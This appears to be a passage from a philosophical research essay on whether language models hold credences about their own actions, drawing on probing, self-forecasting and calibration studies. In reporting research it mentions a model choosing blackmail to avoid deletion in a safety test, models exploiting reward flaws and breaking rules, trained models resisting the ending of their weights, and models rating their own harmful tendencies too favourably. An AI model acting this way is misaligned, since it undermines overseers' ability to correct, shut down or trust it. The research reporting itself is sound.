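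Training on rewards can destroy *calibration*. If a model is calibrated, then, for example, 80 per cent of the propositions to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are true. Suppose a model meets many multiple-choice questions that it cannot tell apart, and the correct answer is A in 70 per cent of them and B in the other 30 per cent. Pretraining on questions with correct answers would give A a probability of 0.7, which is calibrated. Suppose developers then train the model with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. A model that samples A with probability 0.7 is right 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while one that always answers A is right 70 per cent of the time. Every increase in the probability of A raises the average reward, so training pushes that probability towards 1, even though A is correct in only 70 per cent of the questions.

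A penalty for departing from the reference model can stop the probability of A before it reaches 1, at 0.777 if β is 1 and at 0.992 if β is 0.1. A probability near 1 is badly overconfident as a credence that A is correct, but it is the best available policy. The network may still carry the information that A is right only 70 per cent of the time, but its output probability for A no longer reflects this.

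### Prediction all the way down

The post *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* argues that a language model is still best understood as a predictor. On this view, the model has no reward or utility function, and "it's just prediction all the way down". It infers which world is most consistent with what it has read and continues the text accordingly. As developers connect models to tools and train them to behave consistently, the models' predictions start to affect the world, and an accurate predictor should learn to predict its own actions.

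The post defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true when the predictor believes it. A person who believes that she will pick up a glass of water does so, and that belief counts as an action. Her belief that she will be hydrated is also self-fulfilling, but being hydrated is a consequence of what she does. The post therefore restricts actions to the smallest set of self-fulfilling beliefs that contains everything the predictor knows about how its beliefs move its body. This account goes further than Joyce's by identifying the action with the self-fulfilling belief. If it is right, an agent can't act without having act credences.

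The post's main evidence is the behaviour of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in safety tests. Google DeepMind researchers found that the model often recognised a test as artificial and, in about a quarter of those cases, behaved unethically anyway. In one test, where it could blackmail someone to avoid deletion, it wrote that blackmail "perfectly fits the scenario". The post argues that this shows the model was continuing a story rather than pursuing a stable preference. But a model trained by reinforcement learning to do what testers seem to want would also act on its interpretation of the scenario, so this behaviour is weak evidence for either explanation.

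Applying the definition of action here also assumes that the network's probabilities are beliefs, which is what the argument needs to establish. Raising the network's probability for "mat" makes the model more likely to write "mat". In the same way, raising the softmax agent's 0.731 makes that agent more likely to do a, and we can explain why without calling the 0.731 a belief. The definition separates actions from other beliefs, so it applies only to states that we already have reason to call beliefs.

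A better argument for calling the probabilities predictions starts from the view, held by many researchers, that a language model simulates a character, such as a helpful assistant. A pretrained network can forecast the assistant's next word just as it can forecast a character's next line in a play. If the agent is the character, the forecast comes from outside the agent, like Siri's forecasts of its owner. If the agent is the network together with the sampler, the forecast is about a character whose lines the agent produces. It becomes a credence about the agent's own act only if the network also represents that it is writing the text. The post predicts that models will develop such representations because dealing with people requires them to model how people see them. This may be true, but we can't tell from the token probabilities.

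### Do the numbers meet the standards for credences?

Researchers who test language models often treat output probabilities as credences about the world. Keeling and Street conclude that language models plausibly have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive and the usual ways of measuring them may not work. A model assigns probabilities to tokens, so its credence in a proposition has to be inferred from them. Suppose a model is asked whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club* and gives 0.5 to "Yes", 0.2 to "Sure", 0.2 to "No" and 0.1 to "Perhaps". Its credence that he did could be 0.5, or 0.7 if we add "Sure", or 0.778 if we also leave out "Perhaps" and rescale the rest. Keeling and Street find no satisfactory rule for choosing among such figures, and note that rewording the question changes the probabilities.

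These objections are much weaker if the credence is supposed to be about the model's own act. The proposition "the next token will be 'Yes'" is about a token, and the probability that the model will say yes in some form is the sum, 0.7. A person may also be more likely to say yes to one wording than another without having inconsistent beliefs, because answering the two wordings are different acts in different situations.

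But Keeling and Street's objection about temperature is stronger when the credence is about the model's own next word. They argue that a user's choice of temperature distorts any credences a model may have, and suggest measuring at the temperature developers used in training, usually 1. Their proposal is reasonable for beliefs about films, which should not depend on the user's settings, but a credence about the next word should take those settings into account because the next word depends on them. Reinforcement learning weakens the proposal even for beliefs about films, since the probabilities at temperature 1 are then partly the result of training for reward.

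Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for a belief-like state in a language model. The state should be accurate on questions we would expect the model to get right, coherent across logical combinations and rewordings, and uniform across subjects. The model should also use it to determine its output. They argue that training a system only to predict text doesn't rule out beliefs, because tracking the truth may be how it predicts well.

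The final token probabilities fit the last standard badly, because they are the output that a belief would help to determine, and nothing further in the network depends on them. Herrmann and Levinstein also think that bets cannot reveal what a model believes, because it cannot receive the winnings and may not care about them, so comparing a probability with a betting rate gives no clear result here. They recommend looking for beliefs in the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. If a language model has act credences, its activations are a more promising place to find them than the 0.7.

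### Reading the answer before the reasoning

*Reasoning models* write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The network directly gives probabilities only for the next token, not for an answer a thousand tokens away. Researchers estimate the answer's probability in two main ways. In *forced answering*, they cut the reasoning short and make the model answer immediately. They can also train a *probe*, a small separate program that predicts the final answer from the network's activations.

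In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso tested five instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on yes-or-no questions in four subjects. They trained probes to predict each model's answers from its activations just before it began reasoning. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. On three of the subjects, the score was above 0.9 for 14 of 15 combinations of model and subject. On logical deduction, where written reasoning improved the answers most, it was between 0.69 and 0.88.

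The activations also affect the answer. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the opposite answer throughout the reasoning, the models changed their answers much more often than they did after equally large pushes in random directions. One model supported its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied the choice of whether to call an external tool, which is more obviously an act. Before the first reasoning token, their probes scored above 0.9 on the same measure for both reasoning models on both sets of test cases. The scores fell early in the reasoning and recovered by the end. The probe's prediction at the start matched its prediction at the end more than 80 per cent of the time. Pushing the activations at the strongest setting reversed between 11 and 79 per cent of the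 choices, depending on the model, the test and the direction of the push. One model had at first declined to play a song because it had only a volume control. After the push, it set the volume to 100.

### How an answer forms during the reasoning

How early a model's final answer can be predicted depends on the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tracked two large models using probes, forced answers, and another language model that judged whether the written reasoning had reached a conclusion. On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the probes and forced answers predicted the final answer long before it was clear from the text. In 215 of 522 responses by DeepSeek-R1, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 0.9 from start to finish. On harder graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance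 and improved together. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether a digit appeared an even number of times in a sequence. Probes predicted the answer with about 50 per cent accuracy until the model had counted the last digit, and then with over 90 per cent accuracy.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the point in a model's reasoning at which its answer settles. They made three models answer after every sentence of reasoning, and kept only cases where the reasoning had made a clear difference. In gpt-oss-20b, one of the models, confidence usually jumped after a single sentence, and the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The jump came 43 to 68 per cent of the way through the reasoning, depending on the test, but only 13 to 23 per cent of the way through in a Gemma model. Many later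 sentences expressed doubt or rechecked the answer without changing it.

The later text still had some effect on the final answer. When the researchers altered half of the numbers after the jump, the answer changed in 28 per cent of cases. When they altered half of the numbers in the text up to the jump and discarded the text after it, the answer changed in 73 per cent.

A probe may also pick up what the model is about to write rather than what it will conclude. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They examined the activations of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, just before it first mentioned a wrong candidate in a logic puzzle. One probe was right 97 per cent of the time about which candidate the model was about to mention. Another, trained to identify the final answer, was right 22 per cent of the time, close to the 19 per cent expected from guessing.

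In an exploratory test, Han and colleagues replaced the activations before one mention of a candidate answer with those from before another mention. This changed the next candidate mentioned in 70 per cent of cases but the final answer in only 0.5 per cent. So mentioning a candidate and choosing it as the answer are separate acts, and a probability for one is not a probability for the other.

With Qwen3-8B and different probes on general-knowledge questions, the result was the reverse. The final answer was easier to read than the next mention, and the probe identified the final answer 73 per cent of the time before the text had mentioned it. Because the model, task and probe all changed between the experiments, Han and colleagues could not say what caused the difference.

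### A choice still being made, or one already made?

The probabilities in these experiments are not necessarily the model's credences. A probe's probability is a forecast about the model, like the forecast someone makes from another person's brain scan. Boppana and colleagues found that their probes' confidence was well calibrated, but that shows how reliable the probes were, not what the model believed about itself.

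A forced answer comes from the model, but it is a different act from the one the model would otherwise have performed. Suppose a model would answer A with probability 0.69 if forced to answer now, but would abandon A half the time if it continued and checked its work. A good forecast of its final answer would then give A a much lower probability than 0.69.

An early signal in the activations could also be a credence about the question rather than about the act. If a model thinks B is correct and answers sincerely, its credence that B is correct predicts that it will say B. Han and colleagues found that the probe was not simply detecting the correct answer. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 80 per cent of the time and the correct answer 12 per cent. But this result fits both a mistaken belief that the model's answer is correct and a belief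 that the model will give that answer.

Cases in which a model's answer differs from what it knows would show whether a signal in its activations is about its knowledge or about the answer it will give. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes research by Gekhman and colleagues in which a model's activations ranked the correct answer highest, though the model systematically failed to give it. If the signal followed the model's answer in such cases, it would be about the model's own act.

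Even then, the early signal could be the choice itself. If the answer can be read at the start and later reasoning doesn't change it, the simplest explanation is that the model has already chosen. Levi allows predictions about a choice the agent is no longer making, so these cases don't contradict him. When the model has to count digits, there seems to be no early signal that could be a credence about its final answer.

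In one intermediate case, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning about a Python question changed when it took into account that the question specified version 3. The answer predicted by the probe changed at about the same point. Before that, the network was in a state that would probably have produced one answer, but more reasoning could still change the answer. Joyce would call that state a credence about the model's decision, while Levi would call it an unfinished decision.

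To show that the state is also a prediction, researchers would need to find that it responds to evidence about the model's own habits. They could tell a model that it usually picks B on questions like this one, explain that this has no bearing on which answer is correct, and see whether the signal for B gets stronger while the model is still reasoning. The experiments above changed the question, the written reasoning or the activations, none of which distinguishes a model that expects to say B from one that is coming to favour B.

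## Language models asked to forecast their own behaviour

The researchers in the previous section looked for a model's choice in its activations, but asking the model is simpler. A *self-forecast* is a language model's stated answer to a question about what it would do or say, such as whether it would refuse a certain request. Researchers can check this answer against what the model does.

Early work was more about what models know than what they choose. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues studied whether models can predict, before answering a factual question, that they will answer it correctly. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the larger models in that study were well calibrated when they judged their own answers. Whether an answer is correct depends on the facts as well as on the model, so such a forecast is only partly about the model's act.

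### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues asked models to forecast their own outputs. A typical question quoted the start of a sentence and asked the model what the second character of its output would be if it were asked to complete the sentence. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then gave it the sentence to complete in a separate conversation and checked the forecast. They asked about a property of the output because a model asked for the output itself could just respond to the quoted prompt instead of forecasting.

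Before fine-tuning, the models forecast about as well as someone who always guessed the most common result. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on datasets left out of the training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

The training examples alone might explain this improvement, so the researchers trained a second model on the same record of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself with 48.5 per cent accuracy, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama with 31.8 per cent. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4 per cent accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6 per cent. More training would not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2 per cent after about 10,000 examples.

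A model that had only memorised facts about itself should keep describing its old behaviour after that behaviour changes. To test this, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned their trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This data included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Where its behaviour on new prompts had changed, its forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent.

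The forecasts also tracked how likely a model was to give different answers. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent. If its forecasts are calibrated, it will say 70 per cent of the time that the second letter of its answer would be "a". On such a test, the average gap between Llama's forecasts and its behaviour fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points after it was trained to predict itself, while the gap for cross-trained models was still 21.3. The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, so the models could not have learned the probabilities from them.

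The ordinary softmax agent has no component that reads its own action probabilities and treats them as a forecast, but these models seem to have acquired something close to one. However, Binder and colleagues measured the strength of a forecast by how often the model gave it in 20 samples. The 70 per cent is therefore how often the model wrote "a" as a forecast. Writing a forecast is itself an act, so all our questions about token probabilities apply to this figure too.

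The advantage disappeared on harder questions. When asked about the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story, the trained models did no better than always guessing the most common result. They could predict whether they would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", but a different model could predict this about as well. Llama scored 74.5 per cent on itself, and GPT-4o scored 76.5 per cent on Llama. Binder and colleagues suggest that the models forecast by *self-simulation*, in which the network works out what its next word would be while processing the question, then extracts a property such as its second letter. It could not work out a whole film review in this way.

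### Describing behaviour learned in training

Other forecasts concern what a model tends to do. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) describes an experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to behave in particular ways, such as writing insecure code. The models could then describe their behaviour, for example by writing "The code I write is insecure", although nobody had trained them on such descriptions.

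Song and colleagues suggest that pretraining texts may already link insecure code with talk about writing insecure code, in which case the model need not have observed anything about itself. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) also calls the ability unreliable without further training, and *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that it was domain-specific.

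*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which researchers trained models to choose between options using randomly assigned weights for the options' attributes. When asked in a separate conversation how heavily they weighted each attribute, the models gave answers that correlated with the real weights at 0.54 and 0.50. Untrained models could not guess the weights (0.10 and −0.01). But the training may have stored a description of the model's preferences alongside the preferences themselves. The model would then be recalling a fact about itself, as a person might recall her blood type.

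### Is the agent better placed than an onlooker?

Hájek thinks it would be odd if onlookers could have credences about a person's choice while she could not, because she has introspective evidence of her own will as well as the public evidence. "You get to make the news", he writes in a passage that Liu and Price quote. Experiments with an outside predictor test whether language models have any advantage of this kind in forecasting their own behaviour.

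Song and colleagues argue that Binder's comparison does not isolate introspection, because models may predict other models better the more they resemble them, and every model resembles itself most. They therefore included pairs of models that differed only in their random starting point. They measured how much more probable each of 21 models made one sentence than another, and asked the model which sentence was better English. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. Its answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of the other model in such a pair. The same was true when they asked which of two words better continued a text.

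This is weaker evidence against Hájek than it looks. It is a null result, as *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) points out, and the models had no training in self-prediction. Asking a model which word is *better* is also different from asking which word it would write. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses both papers and concludes that models predict themselves better than they predict others, because a model predicting itself shares learned abstractions with its target, but that this does not show awareness of their own processing.

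Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran a broader test on twelve models (counting three of them twice, with and without reasoning). They measured nine sets of behaviour, such as giving way to a user who objects, exploiting flaws in a reward, and breaking a company's policy. They then asked each model how often it would behave in these ways under various conditions, and correlated the forecasts with the measured rates.

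| Source of the forecast | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its own record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| An outside model, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given those questions but asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, given those questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |
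| The average behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

A model's answers about itself fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (0.25 against 0.27). The larger models were not significantly better at this. Where a high rate would be harmful, models estimated their own rates 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those of AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models have a theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text, and a bias in their own favour. But they also found that a model's self-forecasts helped slightly to predict its behaviour even after accounting for the behaviour of the other models (partial correlation 0.12).

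The other recent results are mixed. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two small models learned to judge claims about their own behaviour, but neither judged claims about itself better than the other model did after training on the same data. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) reviews a claim that a model can identify its own sampling temperature after writing a sentence. A different model can infer the temperature just as well from the same sentence, which is unsurprising because the network has no access to the temperature setting.

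By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's own explanations helped third parties predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models did, including stronger models. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), without fine-tuning. They chose tasks on which models give very different answers. Their comparison does not separate self-knowledge from the effect of resemblance between the predicting and predicted models, an objection Song and colleagues also raised to Binder's work.

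Models forecast their own behaviour best when they can produce the answer within the forecast. Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder's training on four models. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the four, improved from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent on single prompts, but its forecasts of its own general tendencies barely changed (from 0.18 to 0.19). Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that the network already represents its next answer while processing a prompt, so training only has to connect that answer to the forecast. No single calculation represents how often the model gives way across hundreds of situations.

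If this is right, the advantage is real but differs from the one Hájek describes. The model works out what to say and then reports it, much as Moran thinks a person normally answers "What am I going to do?", rather than consulting better evidence about itself. When the model would need evidence about its habits, a well-informed outsider does at least as well. Hájek's claim is about people, so these results do not refute it, but they give it little support among the systems researchers can test most easily.

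### Asking before, just before and during the choice

Levi forbids only forecasts of the act that an agent is now choosing. Nearly all the forecasts above fall outside that ban, because they concern hypothetical acts or acts that the model performs in another conversation. So do the refusal forecasts in Gondil's *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026). Four models said whether they would refuse each of 300 requests and their paraphrases, and then received the requests in a fresh conversation. Accuracy ranged from 80.0 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B to 95.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On requests that a model refused only some of the time, accuracy fell to between 56 and 79 per cent.

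Gondil did not test an outside predictor, but we can estimate how well one would have done. He sorted the requests into five levels of harm. Two-thirds were in the lowest three levels, and the models refused only 0.3 per cent of those in the third, although it was labelled "borderline". One-sixth were in the fourth level, where the models refused 57 per cent, and one-sixth were in the fifth. If the models never refused requests in the two lowest levels and always refused those in the highest, an onlooker who knew only the levels and predicted refusal for the top two would have been right about 93 per cent of the time. A model's high accuracy in predicting its own refusals is therefore weak evidence that it knows itself.

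When a model makes a forecast just before acting, in the same run, the forecast is mostly about whether it will succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models how likely they were to succeed at a task. All were overconfident, though most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they would not. When failure was costly, their decisions about whether to take on a task were roughly rational given their own estimates. Such a forecast passes the third test, because the model uses it to evaluate its present options. But it predicts how an attempt would turn out, and Levi does not object to a credence conditional on an act.

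In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) reports a less favourable result: 16 models had some knowledge of their strengths and weaknesses but failed to use it when choosing actions. Telling them how well calibrated they were made no significant difference. A control outside the model cut the rate of confident failures from 0.600 to 0.143.

Training can improve an agent's forecasts of its own success, but perhaps only forecasts that an onlooker could also learn to make. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), researchers rewarded an agent for stating a confidence that matched the eventual outcome. The agent learned to tell earlier which tasks it would fail, but when it succeeded at a task only some of the time, its confidence did not predict which attempts would fail.

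The thesis concerns the remaining case, where a model forecasts its choice while reasoning towards it. None of these experiments measures that directly, but two come close. Barkan and colleagues asked models for new estimates during multi-step tasks, and several leading models became more overconfident as they went on, but these were again forecasts of success rather than choice.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracks both the action an agent preferred and its reported beliefs about its surroundings as it reasoned. The preferred action changed 682 times, and only 14 of those changes came with any of the six reports switching between correct and incorrect. Agents often moved from the best action to a worse one while every report stayed correct. Adding the reports to a statistical forecast of whether the agent was about to abandon the best action raised the forecast's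 score from 0.273 to 0.334, on a measure where 1 is perfect. The reports therefore held some information about whether the agent would change its mind, but a separate program made the forecast, and the agent reported on its surroundings rather than on its choice.

Naphade and colleagues gave models moral dilemmas with two possible actions and estimated each model's considered choice by letting it reason to a conclusion ten times. They also asked the model, without letting it reason, to predict the choice it would reach and, as a comparison, to choose immediately. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its considered choices than its immediate choices were. A model's prediction of a later choice can therefore differ from what it would do if it had to act now, as such a prediction should.

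But asking for a forecast may have worked by making the model consider the dilemma more carefully. In another model, Qwen3-32B, the request spread attention over more of the text, and Naphade and colleagues conjecture that this leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, the forecast is a better-considered answer to the dilemma, and the model has learned nothing about itself. That would fit Liu and Price's example of a guest at breakfast, for whom asking whether he expects to order toast is just asking whether to order it.

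### Forecasts that change the act

Researchers usually put the forecast and the act in separate conversations so that one cannot influence the other. Blandfort and Pawar state this as an assumption of their analysis. In a single conversation, the forecast becomes part of the text the network uses to compute its later output, so it could affect the act.

Suppose a model would choose A with probability 0.6 without being asked for a forecast, but after writing down a forecast q for A, it chooses A with probability 0.4 + 0.5q. If it writes 0.6, the chance of A becomes 0.7, so the forecast is wrong. The only accurate forecast is 0.8, since 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. But if a test took the forecast from one conversation and the choice from another in which the model made no forecast, 0.6 would be scored as correct and 0.8 as a mistake. If the model instead chose A with exactly the probability it forecast,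 every forecast would be accurate. Joyce has this case in mind when he calls beliefs about one's own decisions self-fulfilling.

There is some evidence of such effects within a conversation. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) compares models' self-reports with their behaviour in the same session and in separate ones. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, the reports predicted behaviour within a session but not across sessions. For honesty and a test of implicit associations, the relationship between report and behaviour hardly differed between the two settings. Models that have just described themselves as sycophantic or independent may then act accordingly, or the earlier text may have pushed both the report and the behaviour in the same direction.

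Language models can state a firm commitment to rules and then break them. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), agents rated how firmly they would follow their rules before facing pressure to break them. The three models averaged between 4.90 and 4.98 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no run scored below 4, yet they broke the rules in 2.9 to 6.2 per cent of runs. Because the ratings were almost the same every time, they did not help predict in which runs the agents would break the rules, and the experiment cannot show whether stating a commitment had any effect.

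The evidence is clearer for training. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own tendency to agree, and the training also changed that tendency. They warn that a model trained this way may end up describing its behaviour before training. In their figures this is clearest for a Qwen model, whose forecasts correlated at 0.95 with its old behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour. The Llama model's behaviour changed most, but its forecasts fitted its new behaviour (0.93) better than its old behaviour (0.74). GPT-4o's forecasts also fitted its new behaviour better in Binder's experiment.

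*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training that gave models a conception of what they are, using data that contained no preferences, intentions or actions. Models trained to identify with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject an operation that would end those weights, and models trained to identify with a single running instance became 52 points more likely to reject ending that instance. Neither group became more resistant to change in general. The experiment shows that training a model on what to say about itself can change what it chooses, although a self-conception is not a forecast.

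### The phone in the agent's pocket

Liu and Price argue that a phone's forecast of what its owner will decide is not the owner's own credence, because the phone bears no responsibility for the decision. They compare this to tennis, where a camera system called Hawk-Eye settles disputed calls. While Hawk-Eye is working, a spectator can ask Siri whether the ball was out. Siri would become part of the umpiring system if its call replaced Hawk-Eye's, but it has no part in the decision if it only predicts Hawk-Eye's call. Responsibility is hard to assign to a language model, but we can ask whether its forecast has any authority over its act.

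In Gondil's experiment, the model acted in a conversation that had no access to the one in which it made its forecast. In Liu and Price's guest house example, if a guest says that he expects to order toast tomorrow and then doesn't, the owner can complain about his prediction but cannot charge him for the toast. Similarly, a model that forecasts a refusal and later complies has made a bad prediction, but it has not gone back on a decision.

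Whether such a forecast belongs to the agent depends on what we count as the agent. If the agent is a single conversation, the forecast comes from outside it, as the phone's does. If the agent is the network, which is the same in both conversations, the forecast is the agent's own view, but about an act on another occasion. Either way, the forecast is not a credence about an act that the agent is now choosing.

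Updating the phone's forecasting software doesn't change its owner's taste in wine, but a language model computes its forecasts and its choices with the same weights, so training the forecasts can change the choices. A typical phone would also have better information about its owner than an untrained model has about itself. Siri can use the man's own purchases and bookings, whereas Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that a model not trained to forecast its own behaviour draws mostly on what it has learned about AI assistants in general.

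When a model forecasts its choice and makes it in the same conversation, the forecast may determine the choice. If writing "I will choose A" makes the model choose A, the sentence works as a decision. If the model goes on weighing the options and sometimes chooses B, the sentence may be a prediction made while the model is still deliberating. Levi and Spohn said that a deliberating agent should not predict its own choice.

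Researchers could look for a language model's prediction of its own choice by copying its unfinished reasoning and asking only the copy what the model will choose. The copy's answer could not affect the original's choice, so it would be something like a forecast from a very well-informed observer. Asking the original as well would show how much the question changes the choice. The researchers would also need a different model to forecast the choice from the same reasoning, to tell whether the deliberating model knew anything about its choice that an observer did not.

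## Whether such systems deliberate in the sense the thesis requires

Self-AIXI assigns a probability to the act it is about to take, revises its self-model after seeing what it did, and usually chooses well. The no-act-credence thesis is that a *deliberating* agent *should* have no credences in its own acts. Self-AIXI is therefore a counterexample only if it deliberates and if the credences it has can count against a claim about the credences it should have.

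### What a working machine could refute

Levi claimed that a probability for an act is useless in choosing that act, and that the rule of choice becomes empty if the probability works as an ordinary credence. He did not claim that no system can hold such a probability while selecting the act, which a short program modelled on Self-AIXI would disprove. He allows a person to attach numbers to her options that play no role in her choice, so a machine may have them too.

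Askell claims in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* that some free choices are impossible to predict, but she sets aside agents that choose at random, so a softmax learner, which chooses at random, is not a counterexample. A predictable deterministic program would be a counterexample only if we agreed that it was free to choose.

AlphaGo Zero uses its move probabilities to direct its search, so if they are act credences, some act credences are useful. Spohn's narrower point, that an option's value does not depend on how likely the agent is to take it, still holds unless something in the world responds to the agent's probabilities, as Death does in the Aleppo story. In *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, Herrmann (2023) notes an apparent exception: Richard Jeffrey's formula for the value of an act divides by the act's probability. The result is the same whatever that probability is, much as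 it is when the embedded agent divides by its own 0.26.

A norm is harder to refute by example. A chess program that leaves its king exposed does not disprove the advice to protect the king, but if it keeps winning that way, we have some reason to doubt the advice. Herrmann reports a related objection by Rabinowicz to Spohn, that a theorist may leave out act probabilities if they are merely useless but must show that they do harm in order to forbid them. In the earlier cases, the harm came from certainty or from predictions of later acts. An intermediate credence in the present act did not harm Self-AIXI or the embedded agent. This is evidence against a norm based on harm, but Levi's norm is based on the claim that act credences would make the rule of choice empty.

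The norm also comes in several strengths. Hájek attacks it as the claim that a deliberator "cannot rationally have" credences in her options. Vavova describes it as the view that it is not rational to *take into account* predictions of what one will do. Joyce's principle, in a passage that Liu and Price quote, only permits the deliberator to "legitimately ignore" such evidence. The original version of Self-AIXI has a forecast of its present act but ignores it when choosing, so it violates Hájek's version, complies with Vavova's, and does what Joyce's permits.

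### Levi's rational automata

For Levi, an agent deliberates when it has options under its control and uses the principles of rational choice to separate the admissible ones from the rest. In a 1997 book that Herrmann quotes at length, Levi contrasts this with an engineer's use of the same principles as a blueprint for a machine. He calls such a machine a "rational automaton" and writes, "Rational automata can predict their own choices. Rational agents cannot." So Levi already allowed for machines that predict their own acts, and he did not regard them as counterexamples to the thesis.

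This defence would be circular if automata differed from agents only in predicting their own choices, because any machine with act credences would then be an automaton by definition. Levi does give a separate criterion, that an agent applies the principles in evaluating its own options. But Self-AIXI appears to meet it, since it compares its acts and rejects the worse ones while predicting what it will do.

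Levi's best reply concerns timing. His claim is about what he calls the "Moment of Truth", when an agent has a clear enough view of its options, beliefs and values to apply the rule of choice. But if the agent knows at this point that L is worth 0.8 and R is worth 0.6, and that it always takes the better act, it can infer that it will take L. In Herrmann's reconstruction of a 1979 argument by Frederic Schick, the agent can predict its act without believing itself rational, as long as it knows its own rule of choice, whatever that rule is, and expects to follow it without changing its mind.

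Self-AIXI can still give L a probability of 0.3 after its calculation has favoured L, because its self-model does not use the result. The 0.3 comes from ignorance about itself, and an agent that combined everything it knew would replace it with 1. Brian Skyrms, whom Herrmann quotes, says that decision theory must walk a tightrope between too much self-knowledge and too little. The five-and-ten agent has too much, and Self-AIXI in this example has too little. Self-AIXI is therefore evidence that an agent with limited self-knowledge can have act credences and choose well, which Levi can accept without giving up his claim about an agent at the Moment of Truth.

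Accurate forecasts would not settle the matter either. Levi distinguishes predictions that express full belief, which are true or false, from judgements of probability, which are neither. Even with a good forecasting record, Self-AIXI's judgement that its next act has probability 0.99 would therefore not be true, and Levi could still ask whether Self-AIXI should have made it.

### Taking responsibility for an act

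Liu and Price defend the thesis for deliberation in the sense of taking responsibility for one's acts and beliefs, where the agent is whatever takes that responsibility. They accept that the thesis fails if these words are used more loosely. Someone can keep a record of an earlier forecast while deliberating and still call it a credence, even though it no longer guides her. A programmer could give a machine such a record in a few lines of code, but this would not refute their view.

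It is unclear what taking responsibility would mean for a machine. If it means being morally responsible, Sripada argues in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* that no reinforcement learner qualifies. A designer or biology fixes the learner's reward function, and learning improves the agent's acts by that standard but cannot change the standard. If the function rewards bad acts, the agent can do good ones by accident or in ignorance, but it cannot choose them knowingly and competently. Sripada considers several ways around this limit. Choosing at random makes the agent harder to predict without giving it new aims, and a second reward function that selects the first is itself fixed.

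Sripada thinks it plausible that humans are reinforcement learners too, in which case the argument also applies to us. If deliberating required moral responsibility of this deep kind, the no-act-credence thesis might then apply to nobody. Liu and Price need only a weaker kind of responsibility. Their hotel guest must pay for the toast he orders because his answer settled whether he would have it, even if he is not ultimately responsible for liking toast.

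The lighter notion still excludes the softmax learner. A random draw determines what it does, as a coin toss might, and the learner has no commitment to the result. A language model that announces a choice and then acts on it comes closer, particularly if it can give its reasons and revise the choice if they turn out to be bad. Even then, the developer or the user will usually bear the consequences.

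### Probabilities that track what is desirable

Herrmann proposes a test that does not use the notion of responsibility. Decision theorists normally stipulate which options an agent has, but he wants to infer them from the agent's own credences and values. Roughly, an agent takes itself to control a set of mutually exclusive possibilities if its probabilities for them track how desirable they are, which he calls *desirability tracking*.

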